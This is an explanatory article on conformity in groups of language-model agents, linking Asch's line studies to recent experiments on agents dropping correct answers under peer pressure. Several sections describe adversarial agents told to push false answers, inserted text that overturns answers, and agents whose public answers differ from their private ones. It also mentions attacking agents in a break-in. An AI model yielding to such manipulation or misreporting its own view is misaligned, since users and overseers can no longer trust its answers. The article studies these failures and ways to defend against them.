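# Conformity in groups of language-model agents, and dissent, delay and re-derivation as defences against false claims

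## How language-model agents answer in groups, and what Asch found in people

Conformity in groups of language-model agents is the tendency of a model to give up its own answer and adopt the one that the models around it have given. A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time, and an agent here is a language model that takes part in a task and can read what other models have written. Developers put agents together to write software, do research and answer questions. When several agents agree on a wrong answer, another agent that had the right one often drops it, which enlarges the majority that the next agent sees. A designer can try to break this process by adding an agent that disagrees, by making agents wait before they accept a claim, or by making them work out the answer again. Any of these defences may also keep an agent from accepting a correction it needed,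 so designers have to weigh the errors a defence prevents against the corrections it blocks.

### One question and three agents

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and the question is how the final price compares with the original. The correct answer is 4% lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A controlling program sends the question to three agents separately, so none of them sees the others' answers at first. Agent A answers "4% lower", and agents B and C answer "the same".

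To exchange the answers, the program then builds a new prompt for each agent, containing the question, the agent's own first answer and the answers of its two peers. A peer is another agent whose answer the agent under study can see. The designer decides whether to include the peers' working as well. The prompt ends with a request to consider the other answers and reply again.

Then the agents revise their answers. B may look at A's multiplication, find its own mistake and switch. Or A may switch to "the same" because two peers disagree with it. After one or more rounds, the program takes a majority vote, or it stops as soon as all the agents agree. If B and C switched to A's answer, the group gets the question right, which a vote on the first answers would not have done. If A switched to theirs instead, the group is unanimous and wrong, and the final answers don't show that A was originally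 right.

One reason to use a group of agents is that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. With five agents, the figure is about 84%. If all the agents make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time however many there are. Debate, unlike a plain vote, can spread a good argument from the agent that found it to those that missed it. But it also makes the answers less independent, because each one then depends partly on the others. Designers also use groups for reasons unrelated to voting, such as dividing the work among agents with different expertise or sources.

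An agent's only information about its peers is the text in its prompt. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave one model a question together with seven peer responses, all giving the same wrong answer. An experimenter can write the peers' answers by hand ("scripted" peers) or have other models produce them ("live" peers), and the agent under study gets the same kind of input either way. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) placed six scripted peers ahead of a single subject agent, which answered last. They took this arrangement from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had tried it on American college students in the 1950s.

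### Asch's line experiments

Solomon Asch, of Swarthmore College, described the procedure in detail in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Seven to nine young men sat in two rows in a classroom. The experimenter stood two cards on the ledge of the blackboard, one with a single vertical line and one with three lines numbered 1 to 3. Exactly one of the three matched the single line in length. Each student in turn called out the number of a line. Only one student was a real subject. The others, called confederates, had met the experimenter beforehand to rehearse their answers. They had left a chair free for the subject, next to last in the speaking order, so that he heard almost the whole group before he answered.

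The confederates answered correctly on six of the 18 comparisons, including the first two, which made them look trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. That line differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and the standards were three to eight inches long. The errors were easy to see, since 37 students who judged the lines on their own erred on 0.7% of the critical trials. The confederates did not argue. Asch had told them to speak clearly, not to look directly at the subject and not to feign surprise at his answers.

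The 123 subjects erred toward the majority in 36.8% of their answers on critical trials, an average of about 4.4 errors in twelve trials. Individuals varied widely, with 29 men never yielding and six yielding every time. Error rates also varied by trial, from 17.1% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth. When the confederates answered correctly, the subjects made three errors in 738 judgements, so being in a group had not by itself made them careless.

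Most later writing repeats the 32% figure from Asch's earlier report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (1951), in which 68% of answers stayed correct and 26% of the subjects never conformed. The larger 1956 report gives 36.8%. The difference is too small to change any argument, but a comparison of models with "Asch's 32%" uses the 1951 result.

Asch resisted the conclusion that people blindly follow a group. He pointed out that most of the answers were independent, and took this as evidence that the lines influenced his subjects more than the group did. Textbooks have tended to emphasise conformity instead. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a review of 20 textbooks by Griggs found that 16 mentioned the roughly 75% of subjects who went along with the majority at least once, and none mentioned the 95%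 who defied it at least once. Both percentages can be calculated from the 1956 table, for the same set of subjects.

Mori and Arai repeated Asch's experiment without confederates, so their result could not depend on bad acting or on subjects who saw through it. The Psychologist reported that they tested 104 people in groups of four and gave one member of each group different glasses, which made a different line appear to be the match. Women in that position followed the other three on 3.44 of twelve key trials, not far below Asch's 4.4. The close match held only for women, though all of Asch's subjects were men.

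Asch also tested a variation in which a single partner gave the right answer while everyone else gave the wrong one, and yielding dropped steeply. Accounts differ on the size of the drop. Soffer and colleagues credit the 1951 report with a fall from about 32% to 5.5%, and FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, gives 32% and 5%. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), a teaching summary of an article Asch published in 1955, says the partner cut errors to a quarter of the usual rate, which would be 8% on a base of 32%. The 1956 monograph does not resolve the difference, because its subject is the person who stands alone against a unanimous group. It seems safe to put the remaining rate between a sixth and a quarter of the original, and to treat the decimal in 5.5% with some caution.

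In another of Asch's variations, all the confederates began with correct answers and gradually switched to wrong ones. According to Themantic Education, subjects could stay independent as long as one other person still disagreed with the group, and conformity rose once the last partner had switched. Asch also made the majority's error as large as seven inches, expecting that a large enough error would end the effect, but some subjects still conformed. Later researchers asked whether a dissenter has to be right in order to help, a question that matters a good deal for models.

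### Informational and normative influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence that earlier work had conflated, either of which could lead someone to call a short line long because others did. Informational influence is an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform to what others expect, where meeting the expectation brings approval or solidarity and failing it brings ridicule or alienation. Either can occur without the other, since a person can say something he disbelieves in order to fit in, or believe an opponent he has no wish to please.

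Both can operate in Asch's classroom. The subject knows that the question has one correct answer and that the others are looking at the same lines, and they seem to be trying to get it right. He would do well to trust them if he couldn't see the lines himself, but he also trusts his own eyes, and what he sees contradicts their answer. He is also sitting among acquaintances who will hear his answer.

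Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence in an experiment with 101 students. Some sat face to face with three confederates, as in Asch's design. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed the choices of three other subjects but were controlled by an accomplice. Each student judged two series of lines, one with the lines in view and one from memory, which gave 24 chances to err with the majority. Students averaged 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions, so much of the influence evidently remains when people answer privately. However, some students behind the partitions did not realise that the others could not identify them, so the remaining influence may not all be informational.

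A second comparison produced a larger effect. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, students behind partitions averaged 12.47 socially influenced errors, more than twice as many as those without the prize offer. Seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition later wrote, unprompted, about an obligation to the others, while none in the ordinary condition did.

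Students conformed less when they wrote down their own judgement first. Those who put their answer on a sheet of paper before learning what the others had chosen made between 1.4 and 2.5 errors on average. The protection was weaker when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial. In multi-agent debate, agents also record a first answer before they see their peers' answers. In the scripted designs of Weng and colleagues and of Soffer and colleagues, the agent sees the peers' answers before it commits to its own, so those experiments may show more conformity than a real debate would.

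The idea of informational influence applies fairly easily to models. An agent that is unsure of a date and finds that five peers agree on one has some reason to adopt it. The strength of that reason depends on how often the peers are right and whether they reached their answers separately. Five copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent peers. Deutsch and Gerard also expected people to be easier to influence when they were less sure of their own judgement, and harder to influence through information when they were less sure of other people's judgement. Both expectations make sense for an agent facing a hard question.

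Normative influence is harder to apply to agents, which have no acquaintances to face afterwards. But agents learned to write from the text of people who often defer in groups, and developers then adjust models using human ratings, which can reward agreeableness. Either could make an agent tend to agree with its peers regardless of whether they are likely to be right. Soffer and colleagues point to the investigation of a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the attacking agents called themselves "the swarm" and showed strong pressure to follow group norms. This is suggestive, but such an incident cannot distinguish pressure to conform from trust in what the other agents reported.

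An experiment can test whether belonging affects a model's answers, without anyone having to decide whether the model wants approval, by keeping the peers' answers fixed and changing something relevant to belonging but not to accuracy. Soffer and colleagues told models that they were in Group Blue, without explaining what the groups were. Conformity to a wrong majority was 16.4% when the majority was labelled blue, 4.2% when it was labelled green, and 13.3% when there were no labels. Deutsch and Gerard had noted that when people have no history together, and all are able and trying to judge correctly, group membership gives no reason to trust one judge over another. By that standard, the colour effect is not informational. It need not be a wish to fit in either, since a model could produce it just by continuing the text the way people write about rival teams.

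### Test questions and chain of thought

Asch's lines were so easy that almost any error could count as yielding. Experiments on models mostly use harder material, on which an agent makes plenty of mistakes alone. Three question sets come up repeatedly:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a broad multiple-choice examination with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to law and medicine.
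- GPQA is a set of a few hundred very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a capable outsider with a search engine would usually fail them.
- SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, such as a name or a year, that have one undisputed answer and offer no options to choose from.

When its peers disagree with its answer to a physics problem, an agent can redo the calculation. A SimpleQA question usually involves no calculation. The agent has to recall a fact, such as a year, and a second attempt draws on the same memory as the first.

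Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In the shop example, an "answer-only" prompt would allow only "4% lower" or "the same". A chain-of-thought prompt would ask the model to reason step by step, and it might write that a price of 100 becomes 120, that 20% of 120 is 24, and that 96 remains. The steps help because a model produces each new piece of text from all the text before it, including its own. Once it has written "96", it can easily continue to "4% lower". Many recent models write such steps without being asked.

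The same mechanism can mislead the agent if the peers' wrong answer is already in the prompt when the reasoning starts. The reasoning then builds on that answer too, and the model may write plausible steps that lead to it. Across the twelve models that Soffer and colleagues tested, chain of thought cut conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%, so about half of it remained.

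## What conformity is, and what only looks like it

An agent conforms when it switches to its peers' answer because they gave it, not because of any reasons or evidence they offered. A switch alone does not show conformity, because it could have another cause. An experimenter has to show that the agent would have kept its answer if its peers had not given theirs, and that nothing else in their messages caused the switch.

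An agent that drops a wrong answer for a right one only because three peers agree on it has conformed, even though the group is better off. The agent's motive does not matter either. If it treats the three matching answers as evidence, which is Deutsch and Gerard's informational influence, it still conforms, because it has nothing else to go on. In the experiments in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), a significant number of answers on two of the question sets were neither correct nor the majority's. The setting evidently disturbed the agents that gave those answers, but they did not conform, because they did not move to their peers' answer.

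### Testing one change of answer

Suppose an agent has to pick the planet with the shortest day, and the options include Jupiter (B) and Saturn (C). It correctly answers B. Three peers answer C, the program prompts the agent again, and the agent switches to C.

The agent may have conformed, but there are other explanations. It may have been wavering between the two planets and would have switched if asked a second time for any reason. A peer may have pointed out that Saturn is the most flattened planet, which is true and sounds like a sign of fast spinning. The agent may have switched because "The answer is C" appeared three times in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it. Or it may have written C for the group but would still answer B if no other agent could see.

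Asch had to compare his subjects with other students who judged alone. An experimenter studying a language model can instead restore the exact text the agent had before its peers answered, then run the agent again with one thing changed.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | Ask again without showing any peer's answer | The agent leaves B anyway |
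| Persuasion by a reason | Show the peers' answers without their reasoning | The agent keeps B, and switches only after reading the reasoning |
| Reaction to repeated text | Insert "The answer is C" three times and name no speaker | The agent switches to C |
| Public agreement only | Ask in a separate call that peers cannot see, or read the model's internal activity | The agent answers B, or still represents what leads to B |
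| Conformity | Run the first three controls | The agent keeps B alone and with the unattributed text, and switches when peers give bare answers |

An agent that publicly gives the group's answer just to go along with its peers is still conforming, because they changed its stated answer, though it would be a mistake to count it as convinced. Many of Asch's subjects may have done the same.

Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so running each control once proves little about a single change of answer. Experimenters therefore apply the controls to thousands of answers and compare how often agents change them.

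### Changes that happen without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the controls for instability and persuasion to five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The copies answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and disagreed on 1,048. Eight of these had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs.

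For each pair, the program asked the agent again in three separate calls, each starting from the same first answer. In the self-reflection call, the agent saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. Another call added the four peers' answers, and the last also added their reasoning.

The figures in Hao and colleagues' paper differ between versions. In the latest version, agents changed 36.98% of their answers under self-reflection, with no information about any peer. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection, the paper reserves the term "strict conformity" for the 960 (29.30%) in which the agent adopted a peer's answer when it saw only the peers' answers, without their reasoning. In another 487 pairs, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peers' reasoning.

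In 3,513 pairs, the agent changed its answer in at least one of the three calls. About 55% of these pairs were unstable without peers, 27% were strict conformity, 14% needed the reasoning, and 4% fit none of the categories. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to conformity all 2,436 answers that agents changed after seeing their peers' answers, but in 55% of those cases the agent also changed its answer when asked alone.

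These rates apply only to questions on which copies of one model disagreed, which are the questions it is least sure of, and not to GPT-4o in general. The wording of the request also affects the rates, since "reconsider" hints at a mistake. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, a request to reconsider changed 16.7% of answers, and a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8%.

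Other models differed even more. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers under self-reflection, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed 47.83%, perhaps because they made its own answers more stable. Subtracting the self-reflection rate from this rate would give a negative amount of conformity, which is a good reason to follow each agent and question through all the conditions, as Hao and colleagues did.

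A single self-reflection call is still a weak test of stability. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed. An agent that kept its answer once might therefore have changed it on the next try. Because the peers were copies of the same model, a random change would often produce an answer that one of them had also given, so some of the 29.30% is probably instability. The test can also miss conformity, because it counts an agent that switches to D alone and to C with its peers as unstable, even if the peers led it to choose C.

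In this sample, strict conformity changed 295 answers from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another, so it was not mainly harmful.

### Persuasion by a reason

The 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning seem to have been persuaded, but the changes did not make them more accurate overall. Of these agents, 146 switched to the right answer, 166 switched away from it, and 175 were wrong both before and after.

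They may also have responded to something other than the argument. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer that gave the same wrong answer in different ways. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in, so the rates below are much higher than in an ordinary debate. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 64.8% when the peer also asserted that it was correct. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added generic text, such as saying that the option fits the overall context, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself.

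So more than half of the increase came from text that looked like a reason but had no content. This happened only with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's adoption rate fell from 23.8% with the bare assertion to 11.8% with the same empty text, and Qwen3-Plus's stayed about the same. Adoption was higher with the specific false argument than with the empty text on all three models. The presentations also differed in length, which may account for part of any difference.

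In the planet example, an agent that switches after reading about Saturn's flattened shape may have followed the argument, or it may have responded only to the presence of an explanation. Showing it a paragraph of the same length with no real argument would help to tell which. If it followed the argument, it made a reasoning error rather than conforming, although the group ends up with the same wrong answer either way.

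Exchanging reasons did not improve the group's majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after agents read their peers' reasoning and after self-reflection. The exchange used 57% more tokens than self-reflection. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.87% of the time after the exchange, compared with 42.17% after self-reflection.

### Warning the agents most likely to conform

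Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful conformity with a warning in the prompt. They told the agent to evaluate the question independently first, and to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete reason the original was wrong or incomplete.

They first tried the warning on agents that had started with the right answer and kept it under self-reflection. A statistical model ranked these 1,466 cases by risk of harmful conformity, and the 294 riskiest received the warning. The share that abandoned the right answer fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. This test strongly favoured the warning, because these agents could only lose by changing their answers. Selecting them also requires an answer key, which a working system does not have.

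In the second trial, the statistical model used only information available at run time, such as the agent's confidence and the number of peers who shared its answer, to estimate how likely each agent was to adopt a peer's answer. The fifth of the 5,200 pairs with the highest estimates received the warning. Harmful changes fell by 1.44 percentage points, beneficial changes by 2.12, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.48. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points (95% confidence interval −3.46 to +2.02), so the warning had no detectable benefit.

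The warning made agents less willing to change their answers, whether or not they should have. The run-time information predicted fairly well which agents would follow their peers. Given one agent that followed its peers and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, but only 66% of the time for harmful changes. Much of the risk comes from how many peers disagree with the agent, and that number doesn't indicate whether the peers are right.

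### Repeated answers without a speaker

Hao and colleagues gave each answer in their prompts a label such as "Agent 2", so an agent could have been reacting to its peers or just to seeing an answer several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the label to find out which.

Hu and Qu tested six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on seven question sets. A model chose an option, saw six inserted lines and chose again. In the main condition, the lines all asserted the wrong option that the model had originally considered most likely. They read the choice directly from the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters, so the model could not write out its reasoning. They measured how many initially correct answers became wrong.

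| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Neutral reminders to review the question | 19.7% |
| An assertion of an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
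| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The same, presented as a retrieved reference | 80.4% |
| The same, presented as a corrupted log | 67.7% |

Most of the effect remained when there was nobody to conform to. It did not depend on exact repetition either, since the rate was 65.9% when the six lines were worded differently. In a separate test on two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while one named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six lines, the rates were 74.7% for the repeated line and 62.7% for six different speakers.

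Hu and Qu conclude that a study of conformity should report how often a model changes its answer when it is simply asked again, when it sees the claim with no speaker, and when the claim comes from labelled peers, along with the difference the label makes. In their measurements, the expert-panel label added 12.9 points and plain person labels subtracted about nine. Hao and colleagues had no speaker-free condition, so some of what they count as strict conformity may be a reaction to the text itself.

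However, it's hard to write a sentence that doesn't imply a speaker. In a prompt, a bare "The answer is B" could pass for an answer key or a statement by whoever wrote the prompt, and either would carry more authority than "Person 3". This would explain why adding a person's name made the line less effective. Hu and Qu reply that a corrupted log has little authority but still overturned 67.7% of answers. They also found that the description of the text mattered. In a test on two models and two question sets, the bare lines overturned 97.0% of correct answers, but only 52.0% when a prefix described them as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a repeated answer as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational. If so, the difference between the labelled and unlabelled conditions may understate how much agents rely on their peers.

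The 66.5% should not be taken as typical of language models. Even when the unattributed lines repeated a model's own correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one in 25.7% of cases, which suggests that almost any inserted text can change the answers of models this small. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed an unlabelled majority far less often. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o three anonymous peers with a wrong answer and one with the right answer, it changed 5.05% of its correct answers.

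The speaker-free result is also consistent with an earlier control in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. Adding peers who gave a variety of answers barely affected the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, while adding unanimous peers lowered it significantly. One would expect this if the models respond mainly to repetition.

### Public answers and internal belief

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may not have changed its mind. Changing who sees its answer can give some indication of whether it has. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. This suggests that some of the agreement in those four was for show, but it does not establish what any particular agent would have answered if voting had not been public.

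In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read an agent's own answer from its internal activity while it stated a different one. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which option letter to report regardless of what they thought. The method should have found each agent's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

The researchers then looked for a fact that the agent needed to reach the answer but that nobody mentioned. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, an agent has to connect the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid. Scripted peers answered "Rome", and neither Spain nor Italy appeared in the conversation.

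A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers at every position. The Jacobian lens converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into a ranking of the words that the model is close to producing. Ni and Zou used it to record how often "Spain" was among the top 100 words, out of more than 128,000, just as the agent began to answer "Rome". They subtracted the rate for a country unrelated to the question, so a score of 0 means that the agent represented Spain no more than that country.

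In a second version, they hid the agent's earlier answer so that the agent could not work back from "Madrid" to Spain. The results below are for three unanimous peers, and the scores cover only the agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
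| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With their earlier answer hidden, agents of all four models still represented the original country, so they must have worked it out from the question. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's study likewise conformed less when they had written down their own judgement. Llama, however, gave in more often when its earlier answer was visible.

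None of this shows that the agents believed the answer was Madrid when they wrote "Rome", and Ni and Zou make no claim about belief. A person whose peers had convinced them that the answer was Rome would still think of Spain on reading the name of the church. In most of the models, the agents that gave in also represented the country matching their peers' answer noticeably more than agents that had only seen the wrong answer mentioned.

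Changing the internal activity gave somewhat stronger evidence. Pushing it towards the original country made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated country. The premise was apparently still usable in those two models. But this analysis was exploratory, the strength of the push was chosen afterwards, and the intervention had no specific effect on Gemma or Llama.

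A low score is even less informative than a high one. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other three, although an order gives an agent no reason to change its mind. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that its agents were convinced.

### Asking agents in private

A simpler approach is to ask the agent when no other agent can see the reply. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Believed but Not Said*, using groups of ten agents that discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents were adversaries told to keep arguing for the same false answer. After every round, the program asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call.

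Without an adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended up with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Once they had seen the claim, agents in groups with three adversaries gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Many agents had adopted the claim without telling the group, which is the opposite of public compliance.

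The chat format could explain part of the gap, because a message doesn't have to contain an answer. But agents that were right in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while those that were wrong in private endorsed it in only 34.3%. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model they used to label the messages may have missed some implicit endorsements.

The original private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been summarising what it had read. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agent's own view, 86.4% of the false answers remained and 9.1% changed back to the true answer. They also asked what the group had concluded. In 13.7% of cases, the agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own view, so agents could tell the two questions apart.

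Private answers still depend on the discussion. Each call included the last five rounds, with the false claim in them, and Hu and Qu found that such text can change an answer even without an audience. Before the discussion began, only 0.2% of agents gave the false answer. Whether the others came to believe it depends on whether we attribute the belief to the model alone or to the model together with its prompt. The second is more relevant to a designer whose agent will act with that text in its prompt.

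The adversaries also argued for their answer, so the design does not separate conformity from persuasion. They were a minority of the group, whereas the peers in Ni and Zou's study were unanimous. The two studies are compatible, because an agent could give the false answer in private and still represent facts that lead to the true one.

An agent that publicly endorses a false claim may come to hold it privately. Huang and colleagues studied agents that privately held the right answer and spoke first in a round, before anyone else could influence them. Of those that publicly corrected the claim, 1.8% held the false answer after the round, compared with 27.8% of those that endorsed it. The endorsement came before the change, but it may have been a sign that the agent was already wavering. Only an experiment that controlled what agents said in public could show whether the endorsement caused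 the change.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also compares private and public decisions, but it uses "private" differently, for the decision an agent makes before seeing its peers' comments. Four agents read a workplace scenario, such as a suspicious bank transfer, and each decided alone whether to proceed, block it or send it for review. They then saw comments attributed to peers that hinted at a wrong choice without stating a vote, and decided again. Accuracy fell in all nine models, from 77.0% to 29.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 78.3% to 62.2% in Gemini-2.5-Pro. With neutral comments, the same two models scored 72.8% and 79.8%, so the mere presence of comments did not cause the drop.

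The agents made their private decisions before the comments and were not asked privately again afterwards. They may really have changed their minds, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot fully separate social influence from persuasive content in the comments. But across the nine models, the agents misjudged the majority's private decision in 55.6% to 77.1% of cases. When Qwen-2.5-7B was shown the actual private decisions, its accuracy returned to 77.1%. A program that records first answers before any discussion can detect this kind of false agreement without determining what the agents believe.

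## Why agents yield to majorities and to authority

Whether an agent gives up its answer depends partly on its peers and partly on how sure it was at first. Experimenters can add peers, give them credentials or a good record, let them argue, or choose questions that the agent finds easier or harder. Most of these changes have the expected effect, but peers who insist that they are certain are less persuasive than peers who just answer.

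### One wrong peer and four

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered 14,042 questions from MMLU, 427 from GPQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA on its own. The researchers then tested each model under pressure on only the questions it had answered correctly.

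They then put each question in a new prompt, with a few lines reporting what other AI assistants had answered. They scripted these peers and kept to one wrong answer per question, so only the peers' lines changed between conditions. All but one of the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong answer, averaged over the 23 models.

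| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three peers wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers wrong, plain answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four peers wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four peers wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Four wrong peers had twice the effect of one on MMLU, and at least 1.5 times the effect on GPQA and SimpleQA. When models abandoned a correct answer, they mostly adopted the peers' answer rather than switching at random. They did so in 83.6% of cases on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA. On both sets, a random choice among the three wrong options would match the peers a third of the time. SimpleQA has no answer options, but in 87.9% of cases there the new answer matched the peers' wording exactly.

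However, Hussain and Nielbo did not test the wrong answer without a speaker, and Hu and Qu found that smaller models react strongly to such text. The new prompt also left out the model's own first answer. That omission may have raised these rates, as it did for most of the models in Ni and Zou's study.

Models also vary widely around these averages. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat abandoned 1.8% of its correct answers when faced with four wrong peers, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 83.7%. The 22.8% average has a 95% confidence interval of 15.0% to 32.2%.

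### When wrong peers become the majority

The single wrong peer in the first row had no one to contradict it, whereas a wrong peer in a working group is usually among others who may be right. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one "representative" agent the answers of five live peers and had it make the final decision. Some of the peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer, and the others just answered the question. Every peer added a one-sentence reason, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

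The next table shows how often the representative was right on the science, mathematics and engineering questions of MMLU-Pro.

| Adversaries among the five peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 58.7% | 42.5% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 57.7% | 42.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
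| 5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The first two adversaries together lowered the score by 2 to 6 points. The third, which gave the wrong answer a majority, lowered it by another 7 to 18. Each adversary replaced an honest peer, so adding one also reduced support for the right answer.

The prompt instructed the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the system prompts instructed it to combine everyone's input into one conclusion. An agent that follows the majority under those instructions is partly doing what it was told, so these figures don't measure how easily an agent abandons its own view. But developers build systems this way, and such a system would fail in the way the table shows.

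Ko and colleagues also used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as the representative. They tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenes. Some scenes leave out the answer, and the correct response is then that nobody can tell. With five GPT-4o adversaries, o4-mini's accuracy on the questions about race and ethnicity fell from 99.0% to 27.8% when the scene left out the answer, and from 99.5% to 71.7% when the scene included it. GPT-4o's accuracy in the same role fell to 23.7% and 51.6%. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the agent could check the peers' claim against the text, though the two models also differ in other ways.

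### How sure the agent is of its answer

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models that were more accurate when answering alone conformed less to four wrong peers. The correlation was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Model size, measured by active parameters (the ones a model uses for each piece of text), did not predict conformity. The correlations were 0.01 on MMLU, 0.10 on GPQA and 0.18 on SimpleQA, none of them statistically significant.

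Differences between subjects showed the pattern more clearly. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between average accuracy and conformity was −0.92.

Agents yield to majorities partly because many of their answers are guesses, which they have little reason to keep when four peers agree on something else. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA, where a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.369, so *k* is about 0.16. The other 21 percentage points would come from lucky guesses, which would make up 57% of the model's correct answers.

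To reduce the effect of guessing, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Besides many guesses, this selection removes answers that the model knew but gave up to one peer, so the true rate for known answers could be higher.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the differences to how well a model can check an answer for itself. On SimpleQA, for example, models gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that named a person. But being able to work out an answer doesn't protect an agent unless it does so. Models kept 70.7% of their correct answers in the MMLU subjects that mostly require derivation, such as mathematics and physics, and 76.3% in those that mostly require recall. They had to answer immediately in both groups, and they were less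 accurate in the derivation subjects to begin with.
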